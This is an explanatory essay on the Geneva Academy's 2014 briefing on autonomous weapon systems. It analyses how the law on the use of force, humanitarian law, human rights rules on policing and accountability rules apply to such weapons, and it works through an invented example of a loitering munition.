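# The Geneva Academy's 2014 Briefing on Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law

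## What is the briefing, who wrote it, and which weapons does it cover?

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that finds and attacks targets by itself after a person has switched it on. In 2014 no treaty regulated such weapons as a class, so lawyers had to work out how far the existing rules, written with human soldiers and police officers in mind, already limited them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, or Academy Briefing No. 8, is an early attempt to do this across several branches of law. It was published in November 2014 by the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, a joint centre of the University of Geneva and the city's Graduate Institute. Six months earlier, governments had held a first, informal meeting of experts on the subject in Geneva.

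The briefing is 27 pages long and is written for officials, non-governmental organisations and legal practitioners. It covers, in order, the law on when states may use force against each other, policing, armed conflict, the duty of states to check new weapons for legality, and who is accountable for unlawful harm.

### Authorship and origin

The Geneva Academy's page for the parent project, *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, lists Milena Costas Trascasas as the briefing's first author and Nathalie Weizmann as its second. The Graduate Institute's library reverses the order, citing the briefing as Weizmann and Costas Trascasas (2014), *Autonomous weapon systems under international law*.

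According to the briefing's acknowledgements, Weizmann, then at the Human Rights Institute of Columbia Law School, researched and wrote the text in her personal capacity, and Costas Trascasas, who worked at the Academy, contributed to it. Weizmann is therefore the principal author. The order of names on the website may simply be alphabetical.

Stuart Casey-Maslen was the third member of the project team. In December 2013 the Academy held an expert meeting on drones and autonomous weapons with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and the briefing came out of that work. The Swiss foreign ministry supported the briefing, and Switzerland takes part in the intergovernmental talks, but a disclaimer states that the views are the authors' own, so the text is not evidence of Swiss policy. In 2017 the Academy published Briefing No. 9, in which Maya Brehm asked where, when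 and against whom a state could lawfully use such weapons.

### The law a reader needs

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council has authorised it. These rules, which lawyers call *jus ad bellum*, govern the decision to use force and apply to any weapon.

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs how parties fight once a conflict has begun. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Most of its written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and much of the briefing's argument relies on three of them. The rule of distinction allows parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would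 be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to review new weapons before using them.

Autonomy raises a difficulty here because these legal duties fall on people and cannot fall on a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for IHL, points out that the Protocol addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If a machine picks the target, a person must have made the required judgement beforehand, without knowing exactly what the machine would strike.

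International human rights law protects individuals against states in both peace and war, and it is the main limit on police use of force. It is much stricter about killing than the law of armed conflict. A soldier may attack an enemy combatant for being a combatant, whereas a police officer needs a reason based on what the particular person is doing.

The parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014, and they decide by consensus. The convention has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things.

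### Five definitions

The terms for these weapons were not yet settled when Weizmann was writing. The British campaign group Article 36 noted in *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2014), its memorandum for delegates to the first CCW meeting, that people used the terms "lethal autonomous robots", "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "killer robots". The group also objected to "lethal", because weapons that injure people or damage property raise concerns too.

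Weizmann defines autonomous weapon systems as those that can select and engage (apply force to) targets without a human override. She quotes four other definitions, which differ in important ways.

The best-known definition came from the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used almost the same words in 2013 to define what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He added that the important element was the robot's autonomous "choice" of target and of lethal force.

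In 2012, Human Rights Watch classified weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human *in* the loop fires only on command. One with a human *on* the loop acts by itself, but a supervisor watches and can override it. One with the human *out of* the loop acts without any human involvement. The group used "fully autonomous weapon" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons with too little supervision to make a difference. In 2011, the ICRC reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to learn or adapt, but by 2014 it was describing autonomous weapons more simply, as those that independently select and attack targets.

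Suppose a gun on a warship detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire, while a sailor at a console can press a button to stop it. The Pentagon's definition counts the gun as autonomous because, once activated, it needs no further human act to fire. Weizmann's does not, because the sailor can still override it.

The Pentagon clearly meant to include supervised weapons. The full text of its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), has a separate category for "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems". Commanders could use these without the special senior approval that other autonomous weapons needed if they were defending crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and if the systems did not select humans as targets.

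The narrower definition has some merit because it isolates the case in which nobody can correct a mistake, where the legal worry is sharpest. But it relies heavily on whether a human can stop the system. A supervisor with a few seconds and a screen full of incoming rockets can stop the system without being able to judge whether to do so, and Human Rights Watch's clause about limited supervision was meant to cover that case. Taken literally, Weizmann's wording would also exclude nearly all existing autonomous weapons, since the ICRC now reports that human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene.

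Read more generously, "without a human override" might mean only that nobody overrides the weapon during the attack, even if somebody could. That reading would bring the definition close to the Pentagon's, but it would also make what Weizmann writes about existing weapons harder to understand.

### The definition against the 2014 examples

Four of the briefing's examples are weapons that armed forces already had. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on ships that shoots down incoming missiles. Patriot is an American ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, and Iron Dome is Israel's defence against rockets. Brimstone is a British missile that aircraft fire at armoured vehicles; its radar seeker can look for a target after launch. Weizmann describes all four as having elements of autonomy, then writes that none of "these weapons" is believed to select and engage targets autonomously.

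It is unclear which weapons she means. The sentence comes straight after a list of aircraft, so the phrase may cover only those. If it covers all the weapons, the three defensive systems fit her definition fairly easily, since their operators can stop them. Brimstone is harder to fit, because a missile that searches for a target after launch may leave the aircrew no chance to reject the one it finds.

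Box 4 makes the problem harder to avoid. There Weizmann treats as autonomous weapons certain submunitions that fall outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the 2008 treaty banning weapons that scatter small explosive charges over an area. Under Article 2 of that convention, a munition does not count as a cluster munition if it meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
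- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The exemption was meant to spare weapons that avoid cluster bombs' indiscriminate effect over a wide area and the unexploded remnants that kill people later. In practice it fits a small group of anti-tank munitions. An artillery shell releases two submunitions above a battlefield, after which nobody can call them back. Each descends slowly while its sensors scan the ground. If something below matches the stored signature of an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a metal slug at it. If nothing matches, it destroys itself.

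Such a submunition fits Weizmann's definition well, but it is no more sophisticated than Brimstone, and arguably less so. If it is autonomous, it is hard to see why Brimstone has only "elements" of autonomy. So if "these weapons" means the whole list, the briefing contradicts itself, or comes very close. If the phrase refers only to the aircraft, there is no contradiction, but then Weizmann never says whether the missiles and guns count as autonomous.

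One could argue that these submunitions do not "select" their targets. The cluster munitions treaty uses the words "detect and engage", and a gunner who fires at a particular column of tanks has arguably selected the target already, leaving the submunition only to find it. The Pentagon reasoned similarly. Its 2012 directive expressly allows for submunitions that function as *semi*-autonomous weapons, a class in which a person has chosen the individual target or the specific group. This argument works when the gunner knows which tanks are there, but much less well when the gunner fires into an area where tanks are likely to be. Box 4 does not distinguish between these cases.

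If Box 4's classification is right, some arsenals already held autonomous weapons in 2014, and the states that negotiated the 2008 treaty had chosen to exempt a few of them from its ban on cluster munitions. The exemption would not make every use of them lawful, because the IHL rules on attacks still apply. But the briefing would then bear on existing stocks as well as possible future weapons. The Academy kept both possibilities open when it described its 2017 follow-up, *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian and Human Rights Law*, as a project on weapons that "by some definitions don't yet exist".

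The ICRC has since taken the same view as Box 4. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first issued in October 2025, lists weapons already in use that meet the ICRC's definition. They include mines, sensor-fused munitions of the kind just described, close-in guns such as Phalanx, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking. The paper cites pages 3 and 4 of Weizmann's briefing as one of its references for the list.

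### How the United States and the ICRC define them now

The ICRC now defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It strikes when information from its sensors, such as heat, shape or a radar signal, matches a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence, which is why the ICRC can call mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. In 2011, by contrast, the ICRC treated the ability to learn as the mark of autonomy. The current definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target defined in advance, as well as software that advises a human decision-maker.

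The current version of the US Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps the old definition almost unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had dropped "human" before "operator", but this has little effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The definition still expressly includes weapons that an operator can override.

The 2023 glossary defines the limit of semi-autonomous weapons more precisely. Under it, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but not a model of tank. "Fire and forget" missiles remain semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures maximize the likelihood that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification of a missile like Brimstone therefore depends on how the crew uses it as well as on how it works. The Pentagon clearly disagrees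 with the ICRC about mines, since it excluded them from the directive's scope in 2012.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported in March that there was still no agreed international definition of autonomous weapon systems. It added that the American categories are based on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also found no agreement on what the term means, and argued for an update.

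On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to revise the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary about the risks of a hurried revision and asked what would protect against faster fielding, shorter testing and less room for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes broadening the definition to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence that leads from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

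## When could an autonomous weapon be used lawfully in war?

A lawyer has to establish whether the state may use force at all before asking how a weapon may attack. Weizmann covers this first question briefly because autonomy changes little about it. A state that sends an armed autonomous weapon into another state's territory needs the same justification as it would for a crewed bomber: the other state's consent, authority from the Security Council, or a valid claim of self-defence.

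She worries that a government that puts none of its own soldiers at risk may use force sooner than it otherwise would. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, acknowledge the same concern, although they oppose a ban. They note that, on some views, the very features that spare soldiers and civilians also make it too easy to resort to force. But they point out that missiles and long-range artillery also weaken this restraint on using force, and nobody regards those as inherently illegal. That seems right as a matter of law. The lower risk may affect how often states fight, but a claim of self-defence does not depend on how many soldiers the defending state stands to lose.

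### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Weizmann's sources disagreed sharply about whether autonomous weapons could comply with the rules on attacks. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, concluded that fully autonomous weapons would apparently be unable to follow the key principles of international humanitarian law.

Michael Schmitt, then head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that the group had confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. His example was the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. Scuds were too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but firing them at troops in open desert could be lawful. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a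 civilian may still be lawful if its users use it only where there are no civilians, for example against tanks in remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. Schmitt argued that lawfulness has to be judged case by case.

This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are always unlawful, but a weaker one to Human Rights Watch's main concern, which was modern fighting among civilians. Schmitt himself accepted that a weapon designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell civilians from combatants.

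### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. An air force launches a weapon that circles for six hours, listening for the signal of one model of enemy air-defence radar. When it detects the signal, it dives at the source. The explosion can kill unprotected people within 50 metres. The weapon has no link to its operators, so nobody can call it back.

On its first mission the weapon searches 400 square kilometres of open sea for radars on enemy warships. Patrol aircraft have found no civilian vessels, and the nearest shipping lane is 300 kilometres away. A fast container ship travelling at 24 knots covers about 270 kilometres in six hours, so a ship leaving the lane could not reach the search area in that time.

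On its second mission, the weapon searches the outskirts of a town, where a radar stands beside a main road. The road is empty at launch. Three hours later, a convoy of 12 civilian vehicles carrying 40 people stops 30 metres from the radar, and the radar then switches on.

### Distinction

Under the rule of distinction, a weapon or its user must determine whether a target is lawful at the moment of the strike. An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

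An object can quickly become a military objective or stop being one. A civilian truck that an army requisitions to carry troops is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. A sensor may be unable to distinguish it from a truck full of fleeing civilians. Tanks, warships and military radars are much easier to classify because they are military by nature, so the ICRC sees less risk in using autonomous weapons against them.

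People are harder to identify as lawful targets. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on their motives. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is taking a direct part if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is private gain.

Soldiers also become protected from attack when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless, which can happen within seconds. States disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk. Sensor readings of a soldier laying down a rifle may also closely resemble those of a soldier about to raise one.

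Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Schmitt read this rule as applying only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. He admitted that developing an algorithm to measure such doubt reliably would be "highly challenging", but thought it possible in theory. Evidence that the person is a child would lower the estimated likelihood that they are a lawful target, and evidence that they are firing a weapon would raise it. Human operators would decide how much doubt was tolerable, allowing more in heavy fighting than in a quiet area.

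The difficulty is that a quiet area can become a battlefield, or the reverse, after the operators have set the threshold.

Schmitt also pointed out that people make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing that it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over Iraq, misidentified them and shot them down. These cases are good evidence that a human operator doesn't guarantee correct targeting. They are weaker evidence that a machine would do better at the hard part of distinction, because recognising a surrender requires interpretation, unlike measuring whether an aircraft is climbing.

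In the invented example, the sea mission meets the rule fairly easily. An enemy warship's radar is a military objective when the weapon is launched and will almost certainly still be one six hours later. The main exception would be a ship that surrenders with its radar running, and the commander would need good reason to think this unlikely.

The town mission may also satisfy distinction, because the weapon attacks the radar, not the convoy. The mission would fail this test if the commander did not know what else might trigger the weapon, such as a civilian airport radar with a similar signal. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict to "blind firing".

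Both missions may also violate the rule against attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective", because the commander has chosen only a model of radar and a search area. In a 2023 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bruun, Bo and Goussac describe a dispute over what that phrase requires and how much unpredictability it allows. Even the sea mission is unlawful if the commander must have a particular radar in mind, but it meets this requirement if a type of target within a small enough area is sufficient. The second reading seems more workable, but it doesn't settle how large the area may be.

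### Proportionality

Weizmann argues that people must judge proportionality before they launch the weapon, and that their judgement must remain valid for the whole deployment. This follows from her definition of an autonomous weapon as one that nobody can override, since nobody can then reconsider the attack once it is under way.

The ICRC reaches the same conclusion by arguing that an attack with an autonomous weapon starts when a person activates the weapon, though it accepts that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If the attack started only when a target set off the sensors, no person would be making the legal judgement at that point. The 1996 protocol on mines provides some precedent, since it applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

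Keeping a judgement valid for hours is difficult because civilians can move and the military value of the target can change. Schmitt imagined an attack on a command post that would kill five civilians. The attack might offer a large military advantage early in a war, but much less once the enemy was in disarray. A judgement made at launch can therefore become outdated even if no civilian has moved.

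#### Could a machine make the judgement again?

Schmitt thought a machine could do half of a proportionality assessment, estimating civilian harm. American forces already estimate civilian casualties with a method that accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the materials of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside, and a weapon could make similar estimates. He did not expect machines to assess military advantage robustly in the near future, so he proposed that a person set a low maximum for civilian harm in advance, say X for a single tank. The weapon could then raise or lower the limit by rule, allowing more harm if it found a concentration of tanks or if a tank was heading towards the front.

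William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer and another of Weizmann's sources, also thought machines were unlikely to be able to judge proportionality soon. Human Rights Watch went further, arguing that the test involves more than balancing quantities and that programmers could not reproduce the human judgement it requires.

Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, disagreed more fundamentally, arguing in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that targeting decisions do not involve subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. On that view, the vagueness of proportionality is a problem people ought to fix anyway, and programmers' need for definite criteria could force states to agree on some.

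Sassòli was also more hopeful than most about the result. He had seen people commit many violations in war, and thought it more reasonable to expect compliance from someone designing a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a frightened soldier. He noted that a robot has no survival instinct and can wait before using force. But his argument held only if the weapon could perceive the relevant facts, apply the law to them, do nothing its makers did not want, and receive constant updates on military advantage.

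Later writers have not settled the question. In November 2022, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) unanimously adopted a draft resolution stating that proportionality needs human judgement because it depends on values and on interpreting the situation. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, also describes the judgement as complex and contextual, and examines whether IHL needs to change.

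The treaty gives no figure for how many civilian deaths destroying a radar can justify, and its official commentary allows commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement. Sassòli may be right that the criteria *should* be objective, but until states agree on something more precise, Schmitt's X is an officer's judgement expressed as a number. Schmitt's proposal is more compatible with Weizmann's than it first appears, since a person would still set X before launch. They differ over how far the weapon may adjust X afterwards. Sassòli's updates also require a communications link, which an enemy with air-defence radars will probably try to jam.

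#### The two missions

Over the sea, expected civilian harm is close to zero and six hours is too short for that to change, so the judgement made at launch remains valid.

Near the town, much depends on what the commander could foresee, because the rule concerns expected harm rather than actual harm. As Schmitt explains, an attacker who reasonably expected five civilian deaths but caused 15 has not broken the rule if five would not have been excessive. So if nobody could have foreseen the convoy, the launch might have complied with this rule even if many people died.

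Now suppose the commander knows that a convoy stops beside the radar during one six-hour period in ten, for half an hour, and that a strike during the stop would kill about 15 people. If the radar is equally likely to switch on at any time, the chance that the strike coincides with a convoy is:

1/10 × 1/12 = 1/120

The average expected toll is therefore 15/120, or one-eighth of a death per mission. Put like that, the mission looks easy to justify.

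Under the ICRC's approach, a commander must ensure that *every* possible strike would be lawful, taking account of all reasonably foreseeable changes, so this averaging is not permitted. The strike that kills 15 people has to be proportionate by itself, and it may well not be. Schmitt's wording is less strict. He describes a violation as launching a weapon into a situation where its attacks are *likely* to cause excessive harm, and a one-in-120 chance is not "likely" in any ordinary sense.

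The treaty text, which covers attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, does not clearly support one reading over the other. The ICRC's reading prevents a commander from using an average to hide a foreseeable disaster. But it depends heavily on how "reasonably" is interpreted, because almost any weapon could cause excessive harm in some conceivable circumstances.

How to assess the strike's military advantage is also open to argument. If the radar strike is part of a coordinated attack on the enemy's air defences, the ICRC accepts that the commander may assess its advantage in light of the whole attack. But if the weapon is just destroying whatever radars it finds, the commander has to justify each strike separately.

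### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. More specifically, they must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or minimise civilian harm;
- refrain from launching an attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm;
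- call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target is not a military objective or that civilian harm would be excessive;
- give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit;
- choose the target likely to endanger civilians least, where several would give a similar military advantage.

States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Weizmann maintains that a weapon's technical limits do not excuse a breach, and therefore rejects the kind of argument that would remove the duty to recall a weapon because it cannot be recalled.

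This is because the duty to take precautions belongs to the attacker, who usually has more than one weapon. A commander who picks a weapon without a communications link has chosen that limitation. The ICRC says explicitly that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon or method. If a different weapon would let a person see the convoy and stop the attack, the rules may require the commander to use that weapon.

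Schmitt applied the duty in much the same way. If a surveillance drone could help locate enemy forces before the launch, and sending it was militarily feasible, the attacker could not rely on the autonomous weapon alone. But he allowed for cases where the drone would be in too much danger or would be more useful elsewhere. Sassòli thought lawyers would have to redefine feasibility for attacks with autonomous systems.

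Autonomy can also help here. Anderson and colleagues point out that a faster weapon leaves less time after it identifies a target for the target to move or for civilians to come near. They cite the 2011 war in Libya, where crewed NATO aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit mobile vehicles accurately on an urban battlefield. This advantage applies to the time between detection and strike, which might be 20 seconds in the town example. An autonomous weapon can also lengthen the time between the commander's judgement and the strike, which is three hours in that example.

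The aerial search, the small area and the six-hour limit may be sufficient precautions for the sea mission, provided the weapon destroys itself if it finds nothing. For the town mission, the commander could have put a drone over the road, limited the search to a few minutes, or used a weapon that an operator could divert. If any of these precautions was feasible, failing to take it would probably breach Article 57, even if nobody had predicted the convoy.

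If no precautions were feasible, an attack would still have to satisfy the other rules. The duty to take precautions covers only those that are feasible, but the bans on attacking civilians and on disproportionate attacks have no such exception.

### Current use and the limits of "uncluttered"

Weizmann concludes that lawful use is plausible in static, uncluttered settings and much harder in populated ones. The March 2026 version of the ICRC's position paper describes military practice that largely fits this conclusion. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, military radars and warships. Most are used only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers and similar measures, and many are fixed in place. Anderson and colleagues described a similar pattern in 2014, when the sophisticated systems in service were mostly defences against other machines, at sea or in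 the air.

The fit does not prove that the law requires these limits, since armed forces also have practical reasons to keep such weapons away from crowded places. Mines are a serious exception. The ICRC reports that armed forces have used them with far fewer restrictions and that the consequences for civilians have been unacceptable.

The ICRC also warns that the limits are loosening. It cites AI in targeting, the development of swarms, and a wider range of targets and situations, including the offensive use of loitering munitions. Because the paper describes trends in military interest and investment and does not count attacks, it is better evidence of the direction of change than of how much practice has already changed.

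The ICRC's legal analysis shows a gap in Weizmann's conclusion. An empty desert occupied only by an infantry platoon is a static and uncluttered setting, but a soldier may surrender or collapse from a wound after someone has activated the weapon. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violating IHL. Lawful use therefore depends on the kind of target as well as the number of civilians nearby, and on the size of the search area, the length of the search and the number of strikes. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit all of these.

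Using an autonomous weapon in an area without civilians helps only if the weapon stays there and behaves as its users expect. Schmitt accepted that a weapon unable to recognise civilians would need geographical limits, and Bruun and colleagues hold that users must be able to foresee and limit a weapon's effects. The ICRC doubts that a commander could do this with a machine-learning system that changes how it works after activation, and thinks such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature. A weapon's behaviour is even harder to predict in war because the enemy has good reason to deceive its sensors or hack its software.

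## Could police use such weapons, and who answers for unlawful harm?

Human rights law's stricter limits on force apply to police and to soldiers doing police work, such as keeping order in an occupied town. Christof Heyns expected autonomous weapons to reach such settings. In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he observed that armed drones had spread easily beyond recognised battlefields and warned that governments could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations or terrorise their own populations.

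### Why the policing rules are stricter

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids "arbitrary" killing. The main guidance on what this means for police is the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990. Officers must try non-violent means first and use as little force as possible. Under Principle 9, they may use firearms only:

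- to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury;
- to prevent a particularly serious crime involving grave threat to life;
- to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists, or to prevent that person's escape.

Police may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life", so they should capture a suspect if they can. On the usual view of the law of war, a soldier has no general duty to try to capture an enemy combatant before shooting.

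Weizmann applies three requirements to autonomous weapons: necessity, proportionality and precaution.

Force is necessary only for as long as nothing milder would work. The justification for shooting a man with a knife normally ends when he drops it. A machine would have to recognise the threat, assess whether talking or waiting might end it, and detect when it had passed.

The machine may also change the behaviour it has to assess. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, points out that people confronted by an armed robot may not know how to act, and may show fear or anxiety that they would not show in front of an officer. The robot may misclassify this as a threat. Better sensors would not remove the problem, although experience of real encounters might reduce it. Much of the group's other reasoning relies on the forecast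 that software is unlikely ever to interpret people as well as people do, which is a weaker basis for a permanent legal conclusion than the argument about changed behaviour.

Proportionality in policing differs from proportionality in the law of war, which counts harm to civilians but not the deaths of enemy soldiers. A police officer must also weigh the harm to the suspect against the seriousness of the threat. Suppose a thief is fleeing with a stolen phone and an officer can stop him only by shooting. Shooting may be necessary to recover the phone, but it is plainly disproportionate. Schmitt thought software could feasibly estimate bystander casualties in military attacks, but such software would leave out harm to the suspect, a central part of the police test.

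Precaution concerns how an operation is planned. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the killing of three IRA members in Gibraltar by British soldiers who honestly but wrongly believed that the three were about to set off a bomb. The court did not fault the soldiers for firing, but it found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar instead of stopping them at the border and had given the soldiers mistaken assumptions as facts. With an autonomous weapon, most human decisions are planning decisions, so this scrutiny would apply to whoever chose the weapon, set its thresholds and decided where to put it.

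### Crowds, prison perimeters and hostages

Weizmann's examples of possible police uses include crowd control, guarding prison perimeters and dealing with hostage-takers.

Crowds are difficult because peaceful and violent people may stand side by side, and some demonstrators carry mock weapons or wear gas masks to make a point. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, addressed assemblies in its General Comment No. 37 (2020). As Human Rights Watch notes, the committee said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if the weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. That wording does not rule out a machine that fires tear gas. Heyns and Maina Kiai, another UN special rapporteur, had gone further in 2016, saying that officers should "remain personally in control" of the release of force, which would rule out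 the tear gas machine too.

A gun that fires at anyone who crosses a prison fence is much simpler, because it only has to detect movement across a line. But crossing the line shows only that someone is trying to escape, and Principle 9 allows shooting only if the prisoner also presents a grave threat to life. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, is stricter and rules out lethal force against an escaping prisoner who poses no "serious and imminent threat" to others. An unarmed burglar climbing a fence poses no such threat, and in most cases an unarmed murderer does not either.

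East Germany set a grim precedent for automatic guns on a fence when it installed mines and automatic-firing devices along its border to stop people leaving. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), a case brought by former East German officials convicted over deaths at the border, the European Court of Human Rights criticised the devices for their automatic and indiscriminate effect.

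The clearest case in which police may shoot to kill is when a hostage-taker is about to kill someone, and a machine might fire faster and more accurately than a marksman. But if officers identify the hostage-taker and the machine only times the shot, a person has selected the target and the weapon is hardly autonomous. A machine that had to work out who the hostage-taker is and whether negotiation has failed could easily get either wrong, for example because a hostage may be holding a gun under duress.

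### Must a person control each use of force?

In *General comment No. 36*, the UN Human Rights Committee also took the view that states should not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", in war or peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. This adds to Weizmann's analysis a presumption against using a weapon when there is doubt about whether it can comply. But the committee did not ban the weapons outright or specify who should assess the evidence and how strong it must be. Its general comments are authoritative interpretations of the Covenant, but they are not binding.

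The comment does not extend the policing rules to the battlefield. Killing that complies with international humanitarian law is, in general, not arbitrary.

Maya Brehm took a different approach in *Defending the Boundary*, the Geneva Academy's Briefing No. 9, using case law about other weapon technologies to examine what people must do when they use an autonomous weapon. She concluded that outside the conduct of hostilities, they must be actively and personally engaged in every use of force. During hostilities, they may leave a weapon some autonomy for uses of force closely related in time and place, but they must limit each attack so that they can notice changing circumstances and adjust.

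If Brehm is right, a weapon that nobody can override would be unlawful for police to use against people, even if it identified threats better than an officer could. Weizmann's three tests alone do not rule out such a weapon, because a sufficiently capable machine might in principle pass them. The answer depends on whether the law only protects people from unjustified force or also entitles them to have a human decide whether to use force against them. The policing standards assume a human officer throughout, but perhaps only because their drafters had no alternative in mind.

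Human Rights Watch adds other concerns, including discrimination and privacy. A study published in 2018 found that three commercial systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph had error rates of at most 0.8% for light-skinned men, but two of the three had rates above 34% for darker-skinned women. Because the study is old and concerns a different task, its figures don't indicate how often a present-day weapon would misidentify someone, but they show how a low average error rate can hide a high one for a particular group. Human Rights Watch also describes a test in which an AI model wrongly predicted that a wheelchair moving backwards would go forwards, and its confidence in that prediction rose when it was given more data.

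Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that the UN General Assembly could consider such problems more thoroughly than the CCW, which has focused narrowly on international humanitarian law.

### Investigating a death

States must investigate potentially unlawful killings. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, an investigation must be independent, impartial, prompt, thorough, effective, credible and transparent. It should normally be a criminal investigation and should examine the responsibility of superiors as well as the people directly involved. The duty can also apply when potentially lethal force created a serious risk of death but nobody died.

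Investigators must also try to establish why the authorities targeted a particular person. They can question the officer after a police shooting, but after a killing by an autonomous weapon they would need to examine its sensor data, software version and settings, and question those who deployed it. Heyns saw an advantage in machines' ability to record far more than a frightened officer remembers. He suggested that states could require recording devices and a review of all footage after every lethal use, regardless of who had died.

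A recording may show what the sensors detected but not why the software classified it as a threat. This is especially likely with machine learning, where even the developers may be unable to explain a particular output. Investigators can still ask whether people should have deployed such a system.

### Prosecuting soldiers, commanders and programmers

Weizmann examines four routes to accountability: the criminal responsibility of individuals, including commanders; corporate crime; state responsibility; and civil claims.

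A soldier who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon to kill civilians clearly commits a war crime, just as he would with a rifle. A programmer who secretly designs the weapon to attack civilians may also be guilty, but prosecutors would have to connect the programming to an armed conflict that might have begun only years later.

It is much harder to convict a commander who meant to attack soldiers but whose weapon killed civilians. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor must normally prove that the accused intended the result or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. This knowledge is difficult to prove if nobody could predict what the weapon would do. Some courts have accepted recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Under that standard, unpredictability may help the prosecution, because a commander who launches a weapon knowing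 that it is unpredictable is consciously taking a risk.

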